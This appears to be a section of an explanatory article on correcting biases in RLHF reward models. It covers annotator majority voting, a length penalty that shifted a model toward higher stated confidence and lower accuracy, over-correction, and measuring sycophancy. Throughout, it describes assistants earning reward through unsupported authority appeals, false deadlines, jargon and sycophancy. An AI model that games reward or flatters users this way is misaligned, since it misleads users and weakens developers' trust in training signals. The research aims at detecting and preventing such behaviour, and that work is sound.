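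Hiring more annotators doesn't solve the problem if they share the preference. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues this about biases from shared working conditions, which checking agreement between annotators won't remove. Majority voting can even strengthen a shared preference. If five annotators each independently choose "experts agree" 62% of the time, the majority will choose it about 72% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that raises the phrase's advantage from 0.5 points to 0.93.

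False deadlines may need a different remedy, because an annotator can't check in advance whether a price will rise on Friday. *RLHS* (2025) proposes collecting feedback after showing evaluators a simulation of what happens when the user follows the advice. An evaluator who sees that the price didn't rise has a reason to mark the answer down. However, the simulation would have to be accurate about the deadline, and a language model may lack the information to make it accurate.

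### When another habit takes the tactic's place

Once a reward model stops rewarding the phrase "experts agree", an assistant might still score well by using jargon or a firmer tone to sound expert. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes how correcting one bias can push training towards others, and why ordinary tests miss the change.

A typical correction measures how strongly the score depends on a feature in a fixed set of test answers, then subtracts that amount:

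corrected score = score − g × feature

On those test answers, the corrected score no longer depends on the feature. But training makes the assistant write different answers, and their other features may change as well. If features follow a normal distribution and the score is a weighted sum of them, the correction changes the average of any other feature by

−gρ / β

where ρ is the correlation between the two features in the starting model's answers, and β is again the price of drift. Both features are in standard deviations. Suppose longer answers hedge more, so that length and confidence have a correlation of −0.2. With g and β both at 0.5, removing the reward for length would raise confidence by 0.2 standard deviations.

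The answers' true quality changes in the same way, falling if the removed feature tended to appear in the starting model's better answers and rising if it tended to appear in the worse ones. The same correction can therefore help one assistant and harm another. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated only from the fixed test answers can reliably distinguish these outcomes, even if the true quality of every test answer is known.

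They then tested a penalty on length by training Llama 3.2 3B with a Skywork reward model and subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens. They ran each version four times.

| Measure | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 52% | 41% |
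| Correct answers to multiple-choice questions | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objected | 58% | 65% | 60% |

At the higher penalty setting, the model did much worse on open questions but expressed more confidence in its answers. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed this and called the penalty a success. Training without the penalty barely changed confidence or trivia accuracy, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain these changes.

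The researchers' explanation is that training pressure moved from length to confidence, which their figures only partly support. The gap between stated confidence and trivia accuracy grew by 19 points, from 24 to 43, but 15 of those points came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. The penalty may also have harmed the model's answers in some other way. The 41% is imprecise too, with a 95% interval from 29% to 52%. Sycophancy, in the last row, showed no clear change.

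Researchers can detect such a shift by training the same starting model once with the original reward and once with the corrected one, then comparing the answers. Best-of-N sampling can substitute for training and takes less compute. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness, and using at least two different starting models. For compliance tactics, the measurements should also include all seven principles and jargon. If appeals to experts fall from 14% of answers to 5% while jargon doubles and accuracy stays the same, the correction has probably replaced appeals to experts with jargon.

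A correction should be tested on answers to the same question, because training chooses between those. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published length correction that cut the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04 across a whole test set. Within individual questions, three of the four newer reward models had favoured longer answers before the correction, but all four favoured shorter ones afterwards. In three of the four, the link between length and score was also stronger than before. The researchers also surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward biases, and none reported enough to show that it had removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere.

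### Removing too much

Correcting for a tactic can make answers worse even if no other habit replaces it. An assistant that opens every reply with "I'm not entirely sure" avoids false confidence, but its users can no longer tell which replies are actually uncertain. If it stops citing sources to avoid appeals to authority, users can't check its claims.

Over-correction happens mainly because the penalty is too large or because the feature contained useful information for the reward model. To find out which, Lamparth and colleagues suggest increasing the correction in steps, from none to all of it, and measuring the quality of the resulting answers at each step. If quality rises at 30% of the correction and falls at 100%, the developer should use a smaller penalty. If quality never rises, the correction is removing something useful, and the developer needs a narrower definition of the tactic.

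Gaebler and colleagues first defined sycophancy by signs such as praise, but praise can be deserved, and penalising it might make an assistant colder without making its judgement more independent, so they had to narrow the definition. In the revised version, the judge removes the user's opinion from the request, gets a fresh answer and compares it with the original. The original counts as sycophantic only if its substance moved towards what the user wanted to hear. They also penalised movement in the opposite direction, which they call "performative independence".

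Suppose the owner of the family photographs writes, "I'm proud of how I've sorted these folders. What do you think?" The assistant replies that sorting by year will make the files easier to restore. If it gives much the same reply without the sentence about being proud, the encouragement is its real assessment and should keep its reward.

This comparison won't show whether an expert exists or a deadline is real, because the claim didn't come from the user's message, so someone has to check the facts. If nobody can, a neutral score is safer than a penalty, because a penalty would also discourage true warnings.

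Banning a list of phrases is a poor way to remove the reward for a tactic. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) warns that such lists can change an assistant's words without changing its judgements, and recommends scoring empathy, politeness, praise and unsupported endorsement separately. An assistant barred from writing "experts agree" can write "specialists recommend" with no better evidence, and the ban also blocks the phrase in answers that name the experts and link to their findings.
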